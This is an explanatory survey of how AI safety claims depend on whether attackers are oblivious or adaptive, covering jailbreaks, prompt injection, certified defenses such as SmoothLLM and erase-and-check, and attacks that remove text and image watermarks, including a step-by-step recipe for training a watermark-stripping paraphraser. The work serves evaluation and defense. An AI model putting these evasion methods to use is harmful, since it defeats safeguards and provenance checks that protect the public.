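# Oblivious and adaptive adversaries in AI safety claims

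## What it means for an attacker to adapt

An adaptive adversary changes the attack based on the defense's design, its responses, or both. An oblivious adversary chooses the attack without regard to either. The distinction matters in AI safety because people usually support a claim that a system is safe by attacking it themselves and counting how often they succeed. If they chose their attacks before the defense existed, the result applies only to oblivious adversaries.

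Several kinds of safety work depend on a decision, often unwritten, about what the attacker may know and do. Developers red-team a system by attacking it to find its failures before others do. Researchers prove certificates, which guarantee that a model's output cannot change for any input within a stated set, and put watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals, into generated text and images. They also run control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if the AI model itself tried to get around them.

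### Attacks and access

Two attacks on language models come up throughout this literature. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts for the third party and against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaks as mostly concerning content that could harm the public, and prompt injections as harming particular users, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files.

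A threat model specifies what attackers want, what they know and can observe, and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is about image classifiers and the slightly altered inputs that fool them, but its reason for requiring a threat model applies generally. Without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute because an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model.

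A threat model includes the attacker's access, but access doesn't determine whether the attacker adapts. White-box attackers see a model's internals, including its parameters, while black-box attackers see only its outputs, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to them. A black-box attacker can still adapt by reading the replies. A white-box attacker has not adapted to a defense if they prepare inputs on an undefended copy of the model and then send them unchanged to the defended one.

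### Where the terms come from

The terms "oblivious" and "adaptive" come from the study of online algorithms, which must answer each request before seeing the next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin et al., 1994) defines an oblivious adversary as one who writes out the whole sequence of requests in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. The difference matters only when the algorithm makes random choices, because an adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can predict all its answers in advance.

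*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) gives a small example. A computer has two pages of memory and a fast cache that holds one of them. Whenever a request misses the cache, a coin flip decides which page the cache holds next. An adversary who sees the result of each coin flip can request the other page and force a miss every time. An oblivious adversary who makes ten requests has less than a one in a thousand chance of making all ten miss.

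The term "oblivious" comes from the theory of algorithms, but in AI security it usually describes a weaker attacker. In the original theory, the adversary always knows the description of the algorithm, and the question is whether it also sees the random choices (Albers, *Online algorithms*, 2003). The oblivious attacker in an AI test typically lacks even the description. For example, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines a non-adaptive attacker as one who does not know the defense and uses one default attack page per case. A static attack set, a fixed list of attacks that testers collect beforehand and run unchanged against every defense, therefore represents a weaker opponent than the weakest one in the original theory.

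### Ten doors

Suppose a building has ten doors. The defense secretly picks nine to guard, leaves the tenth open, and never changes its choice. An attacker who commits to one door in advance gets in one time in ten. A tester who sends in many such attackers will report that the defense blocks 90% of attacks, which is correct for attackers of that kind.

Now suppose an attacker who finds a door guarded moves on to one not yet tried. The open door is equally likely to come at any place in the order, so this attacker needs 5.5 tries on average to get in, and never more than ten. The same defense now stops nobody. The "90% blocked" figure was true only of the attacker who committed to a single door. The guards would still log about 82% of tries as blocked, since on average 4.5 of every 5.5 fail, even though every attacker gets in.

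In this building, the attacker benefits mainly from the extra tries, and watching the results adds little beyond a reason not to try the same door twice. An attacker who picks a door at random each time, with no memory of past failures, isn't adapting but still gets in within ten tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker who lists all ten doors beforehand and works through them does as well as one who watches, because each failure shows only that one door is guarded.

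Watching the guards' responses helps when they carry more information. If each guard reveals whether the open door is to the left or the right, an attacker who starts near the middle and keeps halving the remaining doors needs at most four tries, and 2.9 on average. The attacker with the list still needs 5.5 on average. Real defenses can also reveal this kind of extra information. For example, Zhang and colleagues give their adaptive attacker feedback that includes the defense's explanations of its decisions.

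### Four meanings of "adaptive"

Authors use the word for at least four different advantages, and an attacker can have one without the others.

Knowing a defense's design is sometimes enough to get past it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines layered defenses for systems that answer questions from documents they look up. One layer's detectors were published in full, with fixed thresholds. An attacker could get past them without any computation by noticing that detection depended entirely on one indicator, and that leaving out one formatting choice set that indicator to zero.

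An attacker who knows how a defense works can also train against it. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) studies attackers who extract information from a chip's power use while it runs machine-learning models. The defense distorts the power signal using a fixed, public rule. At the defense's strongest setting, one attack model was 45.5% accurate when trained without accounting for the defense, and 56.5% accurate when the attacker applied the same distortion to the training data. The paper concludes that a fixed, public distortion is obfuscation, and it does not claim security against an adaptive attacker.

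An attacker who sees the defense's responses has a different advantage, because it can learn from them. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) models the attack this way, with the attacker using what it learns about the system in each exchange to refine the next attempt. On this view, a defender has to reduce both the chance that any one attempt succeeds and how quickly the attacker learns from failed attempts. A filter that explains its refusals may be good at blocking individual attempts but still let the attacker learn quickly.

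For some authors, an adaptive attacker is mainly one with a large budget of queries, computing power, time and human effort. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) studies defenses against people who train a copy of a model on its outputs. It finds that an attacker who can make more queries can largely get around one such defense, and it argues that a result reported without a query budget describes the threat model used to measure it more than it describes the defense. Honest users will retry if a defense degrades answers, so the paper proposes that testers allow the attacker at least as many retries as an honest user would need. Nasr and colleagues go further and assume ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They do accept defenses that rely on computational difficulty, provided it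 is the kind found in cryptography and not a few days of work on rented processors.

The attacker's remaining advantage is moving second. Once a defender publishes or deploys a defense, attackers can study it for as long as they like. A static attack set reverses this order, because the defender can build the defense already knowing the attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that even the best existing attacks were tuned against existing defenses, so they may fail against a new one for reasons that have little to do with how secure it is.

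*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) shows how an attacker can benefit from moving last. The attacker tries to infer whether particular data was used in training, and is scored from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Removing the tokens that gave this away cut a naive attacker's score to 0.548. An attacker who knew of the removal and switched to a different statistic scored 0.694, because the defense had removed one feature but left most of the underlying signal in place.

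In most published "adaptive" tests, the attacker has some advantages but not others. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacker knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules, moves last and sees feedback. But it has no access to the defense's weights and gets at most ten rounds of queries.

### Repeated attempts and the attack success rate

The usual measure in all these tests is the attack success rate. It can mean the share of attacks that succeed, or the share of targets on which the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two rates can differ. If a single try works with probability p, at least one of K independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A request that succeeds one time in a hundred therefore succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability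 0.98.

They picked 392 because an earlier study had used it. That study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a rival, but it drew 392 responses per request for its own method and one for the rival.

Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and sampled 50 responses to each at a highly random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Earlier authors had reported 31% for a single try at the same requests and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two teams used different judges to score responses, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition seems to account for most of the gap between 31% and 88%. Repeated attempts count as adaptation only when later tries use what earlier ones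 revealed, and none did in this test. Repetition also needs a system whose answers vary, while an adaptive attacker can make progress against one that always answers the same input the same way.

The measured rate also depends on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge's errors raise the measured rate to 60% for one system and lower it to 46% for the other. The definition of the rate also differs between fields. In work on backdoors (hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model during training), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define it as the share of trigger-containing inputs that set off the behavior, which doesn't take the number of attempts into account.

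### Assuming the attacker knows the design

Security researchers settled long ago how much to assume an attacker knows. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One, in the translation republished in Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system may "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands." This became Kerckhoffs's principle, that designers should assume the attacker knows the design but not the key. Gantmann and Akhawe point out that people tend to forget another requirement, that the correspondents can change the key at will. Under the principle, designers may still keep a design secret, as long as they plan as if the enemy already had it.

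The practical argument is that secret designs often become known. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as ways this happens. Once a design is built into equipment that many people use, replacing it after a leak is much harder than replacing a leaked key.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon assumed that codebreakers know which system they face. To the objection that real codebreakers often do not, he replied that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe," and that it tends to become true over time because enemies eventually identify the system.

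Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning. A secret counts as a key only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets these conditions, but a single random quantity added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

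The ten-door defense fails for the same reason. Which door is open is a secret, but each try reveals a little about it, and the defense never changes the open door. If the defense picked a new open door at random after every try, no attacker could do better than one in ten on any try, however closely they watched. They would still have about a 65% chance of getting in within ten tries, so fresh randomness stops attackers from benefiting from what they learn, but not from making more tries.

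### How the assumption stays hidden

Few papers state that they assume an oblivious attacker. More often, a paper proposes a defense, tests it against a static set of attacks, reports a low success rate and concludes that the defense is robust. That conclusion is about the best attack the threat model allows, but the measured rate is an average over the attacks in the set. For each target, the best allowed attack does at least as well as any allowed attack in the set, so the measured rate is only a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve, and a low value is weak evidence of safety.

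Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one directly.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that limits what an AI agent may do by tracking the risk its actions accumulate. The abstract reports "strong security" on four benchmarks. The attack success rate fell to 1.4% or less on three of them, and from 38.7% to 16.5% on the fourth, where an automated red-teaming agent had generated the attacks. A reader of the abstract alone cannot tell whether any attacker knew about the defense.

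Researchers use a fixed list of attack prompts because it is quick to run, anyone can rerun it, and it puts every defense through the same test. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a string of 20 tokens (word fragments). So researchers reuse published prompts that worked against earlier models. For two defenses that rely on careful prompting, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with a benchmark's static attacks and above 95% with a search adapted to the defense.

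## What mathematical guarantees cover

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, unlike a static attack set. But some proofs assume an oblivious attacker, so their guarantees hold only if the attacker chooses an input without seeing the results of the system's random choices. Other guarantees hold against every attacker, however much they adapt, but only for inputs within a stated set.

### Three adversaries for online algorithms

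In the theory of online algorithms, the same algorithm can have very different guarantees against different adversaries. The usual measure is the competitive ratio, which is roughly the algorithm's cost divided by the adversary's cost for the same requests. Ben-David and colleagues assume that the oblivious adversary, which fixes its requests in advance, pays the lowest possible cost for serving them. They split the adaptive adversary into two kinds:

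- The adaptive online adversary has to serve each request itself as soon as it makes it.
- The adaptive offline adversary waits until the end and then serves all its requests at the lowest possible cost.

For a cache that holds K pages, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio below K. A randomized algorithm can achieve 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K against the oblivious adversary, which for 100 pages is about 5.2 instead of 100. This improvement comes entirely from choices the adversary cannot see. A simpler algorithm, which throws out a page at random, has a ratio of 100 against the adaptive online adversary, but the adaptive offline adversary can force its ratio up to about 519.

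Randomization does not help against the adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if a randomized algorithm achieves a target ratio against every such adversary, then some deterministic algorithm achieves it too. They treat the exchange as a game between a requester and an answerer. If the requester had a strategy that pushed the ratio above the target whatever the answers were, that strategy would beat every deterministic algorithm, and so any random mixture of them, including the randomized algorithm that meets the target. The requester therefore has no such strategy, which means the answerer always has a reply that keeps the requester from winning, and those replies make up a deterministic algorithm.

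### A random summary that gives itself away

Programs that process large streams of data often keep a small random summary, called a sketch, instead of the full data. A linear sketch multiplies a list of n counts by a random matrix with r rows, where r is much smaller than n, and stores only the r results. The usual guarantee, called "for each", is that the random matrix will probably give an accurate answer for any one input chosen in advance. A "for all" guarantee is stronger because a single matrix must work for every input at once. An attacker who sees the sketch's answers chooses inputs after the program has drawn the matrix, so the "for each" guarantee no longer applies.

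Suppose a store uses a very small sketch to measure how concentrated its sales are. The store gives each product a secret random sign, +1 or −1, and adds the product's sign to a single running total with each sale. The estimate is the square of this total, which, averaged over the possible signs, equals the sum of the squared sales counts. An attacker enters one sale each of two products and looks at the estimate. The correct answer is 2, but the sketch returns 4 if the signs match and 0 if they differ. Once the attacker finds a pair that returns 0, they can enter a million sales of each, and the sketch will still return 0 when the correct answer is two trillion.

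Real sketches keep many such totals, which makes them accurate for inputs chosen in advance, but an adaptive attacker can still make them fail. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, studied linear sketches that estimate the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of squares) to within some factor. They proved that an attacker who sees only the sketch's answers can find inputs on which it fails, unless the sketch has almost as many rows as the data has entries. The number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the sketch, and the attack needs at most as many rounds of adaptation as the sketch has rows.

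Their attack begins with random inputs and keeps the ones that the sketch reports as large. A sketch tends to overestimate the size of inputs that line up with its rows, so the inputs the attacker keeps are slightly biased toward the directions the sketch can measure. Combining many of them reveals one such direction almost exactly. The attacker repeats the process until it knows nearly all of these directions, then sends inputs that avoid them, so the sketch can barely measure those inputs. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026), a survey, still presents this theorem as a limit on linear sketches with real-valued entries.

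The failure doesn't require anyone to be malicious. Hardt and Woodruff mention a grocery store that uses a sketch to estimate its best-selling items and changes its stock accordingly. The new stock changes later sales, so the sketch's later inputs depend on its earlier answers.

One remedy is to draw a fresh matrix after each answer, but this is not always possible, because the program may have only the old sketch and not the data behind it. Another is to state how many queries the sketch can withstand. Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, studied a popular sketch for finding the largest entries in a list. They showed that an attacker can break its standard estimator with about as many queries as the size of the sketch. Their replacement withstands adaptive attackers for a number of queries that grows with the square of the size, and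 the guarantee does not extend beyond that number.

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Certificates for image classifiers are "for all" guarantees. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible bound. They wanted to get out of a cycle in which stronger attacks kept breaking image defenses that had only passed tests. Their method works with any existing classifier, which they call the base classifier:

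1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Have the base classifier label every noisy copy, and take the most common label as the answer.
3. From the vote count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label.
4. If p is above one half, certify that the answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

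Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula is for two classes, but it works for more if all labels except the top one are treated as a single class.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.64 could alter a single pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and allowed a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. To get p = 0.9 under those settings, the winning label needs about 90,300 votes.

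The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. If the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of one image "cat," it must also label a fair share of the noisy copies of a nearby image "cat." Cohen and colleagues showed that the base classifier that loses the most votes when the image moves is one that divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, a move of size d lowers the "cat" share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to about 75%, and it reaches 50% when d equals R. Any other base classifier that starts with the same share keeps at least as much of it. They also proved that certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the base classifier than its vote shares.

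Getting these guarantees reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, one classifier labeled 67% of unaltered test images correctly, and its answer could be certified correct at radius 0.5 for 49%. Another labeled 44% correctly, and its answer could be certified correct at radius 3 for 12%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

### What the radius rules out

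No change inside the radius alters the smoothed classifier's answer, so the theorem holds however the attacker finds the change. It holds even if the attacker knows the base classifier's parameters and σ, has unlimited computing power, and studies every earlier answer.

The smoothed classifier's answer is defined by exact probabilities, but a real system can only estimate them from a sample of noisy copies. If the vote is too close, the system declines to answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than R that nearly ties the vote, so that the system declines most of the time even though the certificate guarantees that the label won't change.

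The small chance of error also applies to each run separately. If each prediction has at most a 0.1% chance of returning the wrong label, an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong label. The theorem also requires the base classifier to have no memory. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that would receive false certificates because it returns one label for its first million calls and the other label after that.

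### Going around a certificate

An attacker who cannot succeed inside the radius can make a larger change. The radius measures the total change in pixel values, which poorly reflects what people notice. Slightly darkening a whole photograph produces a large total change, but few people would find it suspicious.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) built the Shadow Attack on this idea in *Breaking certified defenses*. The attack searches for a change that is smooth across the image, has little effect on the average color, and makes pixels lighter or darker without shifting their hue, so the change can be very large without looking odd. It also searches for an image whose noisy copies nearly all receive the same wrong label, so that the smoothed classifier gives the wrong answer together with a certificate.

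That certificate is technically correct. It guarantees that small changes to the altered image will not change its label, but a user may take it as a sign that the label is right. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the attack images had an average certified radius of 0.65 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.47 for natural images. The results were weaker on ImageNet, where the attack images' average radius was about equal to that of natural images at σ = 0.25 and clearly smaller at σ = 0.5 (0.38 against 0.61) and at σ = 1. A rule that accepted only large radii would therefore have rejected some of the ImageNet attacks but favored the attack images on CIFAR-10.

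Ghiasi and colleagues found the same problem with a different kind of certificate, which tracks the range of values each layer of a network could produce. Across nine small CIFAR-10 models with certificates covering changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, about 33% of the attack images received a wrong label and a certificate, while only about 28% of the natural images received the right label and a certificate.

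Attackers can also use certificates to search more efficiently. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, note that an attacker doesn't need to search within a certified radius, so their attack jumps straight past it. Once the attack finds a mislabeled image, it uses that image's own certificate to move back toward the original without losing the wrong label. It produced the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks did. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret, but anyone with a copy of the base classifier and the value of σ can compute them.

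A certificate can also fail inside its radius, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched unmodified models for input changes just inside the certified radius that would change the label. When they measured the size of each change with standard software, they succeeded on more than 50% of attempts against random linear classifiers and on up to 15% against a neural network. With a stricter measurement, the rates were lower but still above the zero that a valid certificate guarantees. Their remedy is to calculate with intervals that are certain to contain the exact value.

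Voráček and Hein showed that rounding can also make smoothing certificates badly wrong, though they built classifiers for the purpose. Adding noise to a pixel and rounding the result can leave traces of the pixel's original value, and a classifier can be designed to detect them. In one example, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, although another point only 0.8 away had a different label. They worried less about outside attackers than about companies that might use such a classifier to pass a certification test. Their corrected procedure adds almost no computation for images, and on ordinary classifiers its certificates were very similar to the old ones. Rounding errors therefore seem fixable, but correcting the arithmetic would not stop the Shadow Attack.

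### SmoothLLM and the attacks it was built on

Choosing a set of inputs to certify is harder for a language model than for an image classifier. Attacks on image classifiers usually have to look innocent to a person, which is some reason to study small changes. A user who writes a jailbreak doesn't need to hide it from anyone and can change as much of the text as they like.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong et al., 2023) adapted smoothing to jailbreaks. The defense makes N copies of a prompt, changes a share q of the characters in each at random, and runs all the copies through the model. A judge classifies each response as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, the defense returns one of them. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

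The paper gives a formula for the probability that the defense succeeds. Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With ten copies, the defense succeeds if at least five fail, which has a probability of 99.4% when α is 0.8 but only 15% when α is 0.3. Voting favors whichever outcome is more common among the altered copies, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on α.

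To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack, a string of characters added to the end of a harmful request, is "k-unstable." This means that the attack fails if k or more characters of the string change and works otherwise. They call this a simplifying assumption and support it with measurements. They randomly changed characters in strings that an existing method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), had found against two undefended models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Replacing 10% of the characters reduced the attack success rate to below 1%.

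SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on a property measured on existing attacks. The formula is correct for any k-unstable string, but the evidence that attacks are k-unstable comes from a search that didn't favor strings that survive character changes. An attacker who knows about the defense has reason to look for such strings. The average prompt in the Llama 2 measurements was 168 characters long, so a defense that changes 10% of the characters changes 16. If an attack still works after 16 changes, k is larger than 16, α is zero, and the formula guarantees no protection.

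Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide, so they optimized strings against a similar defense that does and then tried them on SmoothLLM. These strings worked no better than ones made for an undefended model. This is some evidence for the defense, but it comes from one attack that wasn't optimized against SmoothLLM itself. Their results with PAIR fit the worry about k better. PAIR writes jailbreaks in ordinary language, which language models, like people, can usually understand even with a few wrong letters. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, but only halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4.

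A later paper, *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), tries to fix the assumption. It allows an attack to keep a small probability ε of success after k characters change, and uses data on real attacks to estimate how success declines. The certificate describes those attacks more accurately, but it depends even more explicitly on the attacks in the sample. The paper acknowledges that the estimates may not carry over to untested combinations of attack and model, and that its analysis covers only models with 7 billion parameters.

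### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee that needs no assumption about how attacks behave. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The simplest version deletes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs the filter on what remains after each deletion. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags the full prompt or any shortened version.

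To prove the guarantee, suppose the filter flags a harmful request and an attacker appends up to d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly the original request, so the filter still flags the prompt. The attacker's choice of tokens makes no difference, even if they know the filter's parameters and have tried a million strings. Within this set of attacks, an adaptive attacker does no better than an oblivious one, which was not true of SmoothLLM.

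The method can also cover tokens added elsewhere, but it then has to check many more shortened versions of the prompt. For a 30-token prompt with up to 6 added tokens, it checks 6 versions if the additions are at the end, 165 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and 768,211 if they can be scattered. Using a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per prompt for 6 scattered tokens.

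Versions of the method that save computation by checking only some of the shortened prompts have no certificate. In a test, one of them detected more than 94% of attacks with strings of up to 20 tokens. The strings came from a version of GCG aimed at the filter alone, so the test did not measure how well the method detects attacks designed to account for the erasing.

The certificate covers tokens added to a harmful request, but not rewording of the request itself. If an attacker rephrases the request, the proof doesn't guarantee that the filter will flag the new version. Kumar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, meaning that it flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests from a published list. A filter trained for the task flagged all 120 requests it was tested on. Both figures are averages over a fixed set of requests. An attacker who can choose the request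 could pick one of the 8% that the Llama 2 filter misses, without adding any tokens.

### Certificates from 2026

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also certifies a set defined by counting tokens. The method divides the input into a fixed part and a part that the attacker can change, then runs the model on many versions with randomly chosen pieces removed. If the results are stable enough, it certifies that changing up to a certain number of tokens in the changeable part won't alter the outcome. In experiments on Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Although the paper calls the method "semantic" smoothing, the certificate limits how many tokens change, not how much the meaning changes. Rewriting a whole request changes most of its tokens and could easily exceed the limit.

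A guarantee means little unless it specifies the inputs it covers. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a guaranteed defense that works with any language model, and reports that it is effective against both established and adaptive jailbreaks. Success against the adaptive jailbreaks tested is an experimental result, and a proof about one set of inputs cannot extend that result to other inputs.

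Checking the model's output instead of its input can give a guarantee that covers every prompt. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes a filter that sends each complete response to a judge and replaces it with a fixed safe response if the judge rejects it. By construction, no prompt can produce a response that the judge would reject. The paper contrasts this with the general problem of deciding whether a list of defenses contains one that is safe for every prompt. To show that none is, one can give, for each defense, a prompt that defeats it. Nobody knows a general way to give an equally short proof that one of them is safe.

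The output filter avoids that problem by defining harm as whatever the judge rejects. An attacker can still look for harmful responses that the judge accepts, for instance by asking the model to write in a code that the judge can't read. The guarantee also requires the filter to check the whole response before the user sees it, so it would not cover a chatbot that displays its answer as it writes.

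## Watermarks: proofs and removal experiments

A watermark has to survive whatever people do to a text or image after the model produces it. The attacker has the marked copy and can edit it for as long as they like, out of the developer's sight. When developers call a watermark robust, they mean nobody can remove it without noticeably damaging the text or image.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from new Claude models worldwide to meet European transparency rules, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026). *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Claude's watermark builds on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

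### The green list test

The best-known text watermark is the "green list," which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the model picks each word, the watermarking program uses a secret key and the preceding words to put a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list, then makes those words more likely. Readers don't notice, because the model could have picked any of these words anyway. Someone with the key can rebuild the list at every position and count how many of the text's words are on their lists.

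If a text of T words has no watermark, about γT of them should be green by chance. The test measures how far the actual count G exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 words and γ is 0.5. An unmarked text would have about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the text has 140 green words, z is about 5.7, and a detector with a threshold of 4 flags it. At that threshold, the detector would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 30,000. If someone rewrites the text and leaves 112 green words, z falls to about 1.7 and the detector no longer flags it. A lighter rewrite that left 128 green words would also avoid detection, since z would be just under 4.

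Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. If 70% of the words are green, z is 5.7 for 200 words but only 2.8 for 50. Words that the model had no real choice about don't help detection either. In Every's illustration, only 8 words in a 55-word paragraph have suitable alternatives, and 7 of the 8 match the key. The resulting z is 2.1, and an unmarked paragraph would have at least 7 matches by chance about 3.5% of the time. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, Anthropic says that Claude's mark survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages.

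### Compression that failed until someone tuned it

An early experiment on images showed how much the choice of attack can matter. In *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) attacked five watermarks on images from Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked images.

They began with changes anyone might try, including blurring, cropping, rotation and JPEG compression, and none of these worked well. They also passed the images through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The untuned autoencoder defeated only one of the five watermarks. A developer who stopped testing there could have reported that the other four were robust.

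Lukas and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew how each watermark worked but not the secret key. The attacker made its own key and used it to watermark images from an older, weaker version of Stable Diffusion. It trained the autoencoder on these images to make the mark unreadable while changing the picture as little as possible. A single pass through the tuned autoencoder now defeated all five watermarks, though for one of them, adding a little optimized noise preserved the image better. The best attack on each watermark reduced the detection rate to between 0.8% and 6.3%, and the tuning took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

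The attacker trained against only one key, but the attack also worked on images marked with the developer's keys. Lukas and colleagues consider this a design flaw, because it suggests that the key has little effect on where the mark is. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the key is supposed to provide security. All five watermarks are older than the ones with security proofs discussed below, so these detection rates are weak evidence about current schemes.

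### Paraphrasers trained to remove text watermarks

Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, used the same idea on four text watermarks, including the green list. Their attacker knows the watermarking method, but has no key, no access to the detector and no marked text from the company's model. The attacker trains a paraphrasing model as follows:

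1. Make a new key and use it to watermark text from an open model.
2. Have a small language model paraphrase each marked text 16 times.
3. Test the paraphrases with the new key, and separate those that lose the mark and still read well from the rest.
4. Train the small model to prefer the first kind.

Creating 7,000 training examples and tuning the paraphraser took less than seven hours of processor time and cost under $10. When the company's model was Llama 2 13B, paraphrasers evaded detection at least 96.6% of the time if they were tuned against the watermark they faced, and at least 94.3% of the time if they were tuned against a different one.

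Diaa and colleagues also compared these paraphrasers with simpler attacks on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, using one of the four watermarks:

| Attack | Texts that evaded detection |
|---|---|
| Contractions, swapped words or synonyms | under 20% |
| Paraphrase by untuned Llama 2 7B | 61.8% |
| Paraphrase by ChatGPT 3.5 | 86.1% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 2 7B, tuned against other watermarks | 90.9% to 97.6% |
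| Paraphrase by Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned against this watermark | 97.3% |

Knowing the exact watermark helped attackers little. The largest gap was between changing individual words and paraphrasing whole passages, so a developer who tested only synonyms and typos would have greatly overestimated the watermark's robustness. Diaa and colleagues suggest that tuned attacks carry over because all four watermarks hide the signal in the choice of individual tokens. A paraphraser that learns to avoid repeating sequences of tokens can therefore disrupt any of them.

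In one of Diaa and colleagues' examples, a passage about *Don Quixote*, the original had 163 green words and 36 others, for a z of 9.0 on the green list test. The untuned paraphrase had 125 and 69, for a z of 4.0, and the tuned one had 81 and 78, for a z of 0.2. Both paraphrases still cover the same things as the original. Across the experiments, they relied on language models to judge quality, and they acknowledge that human readers might disagree.

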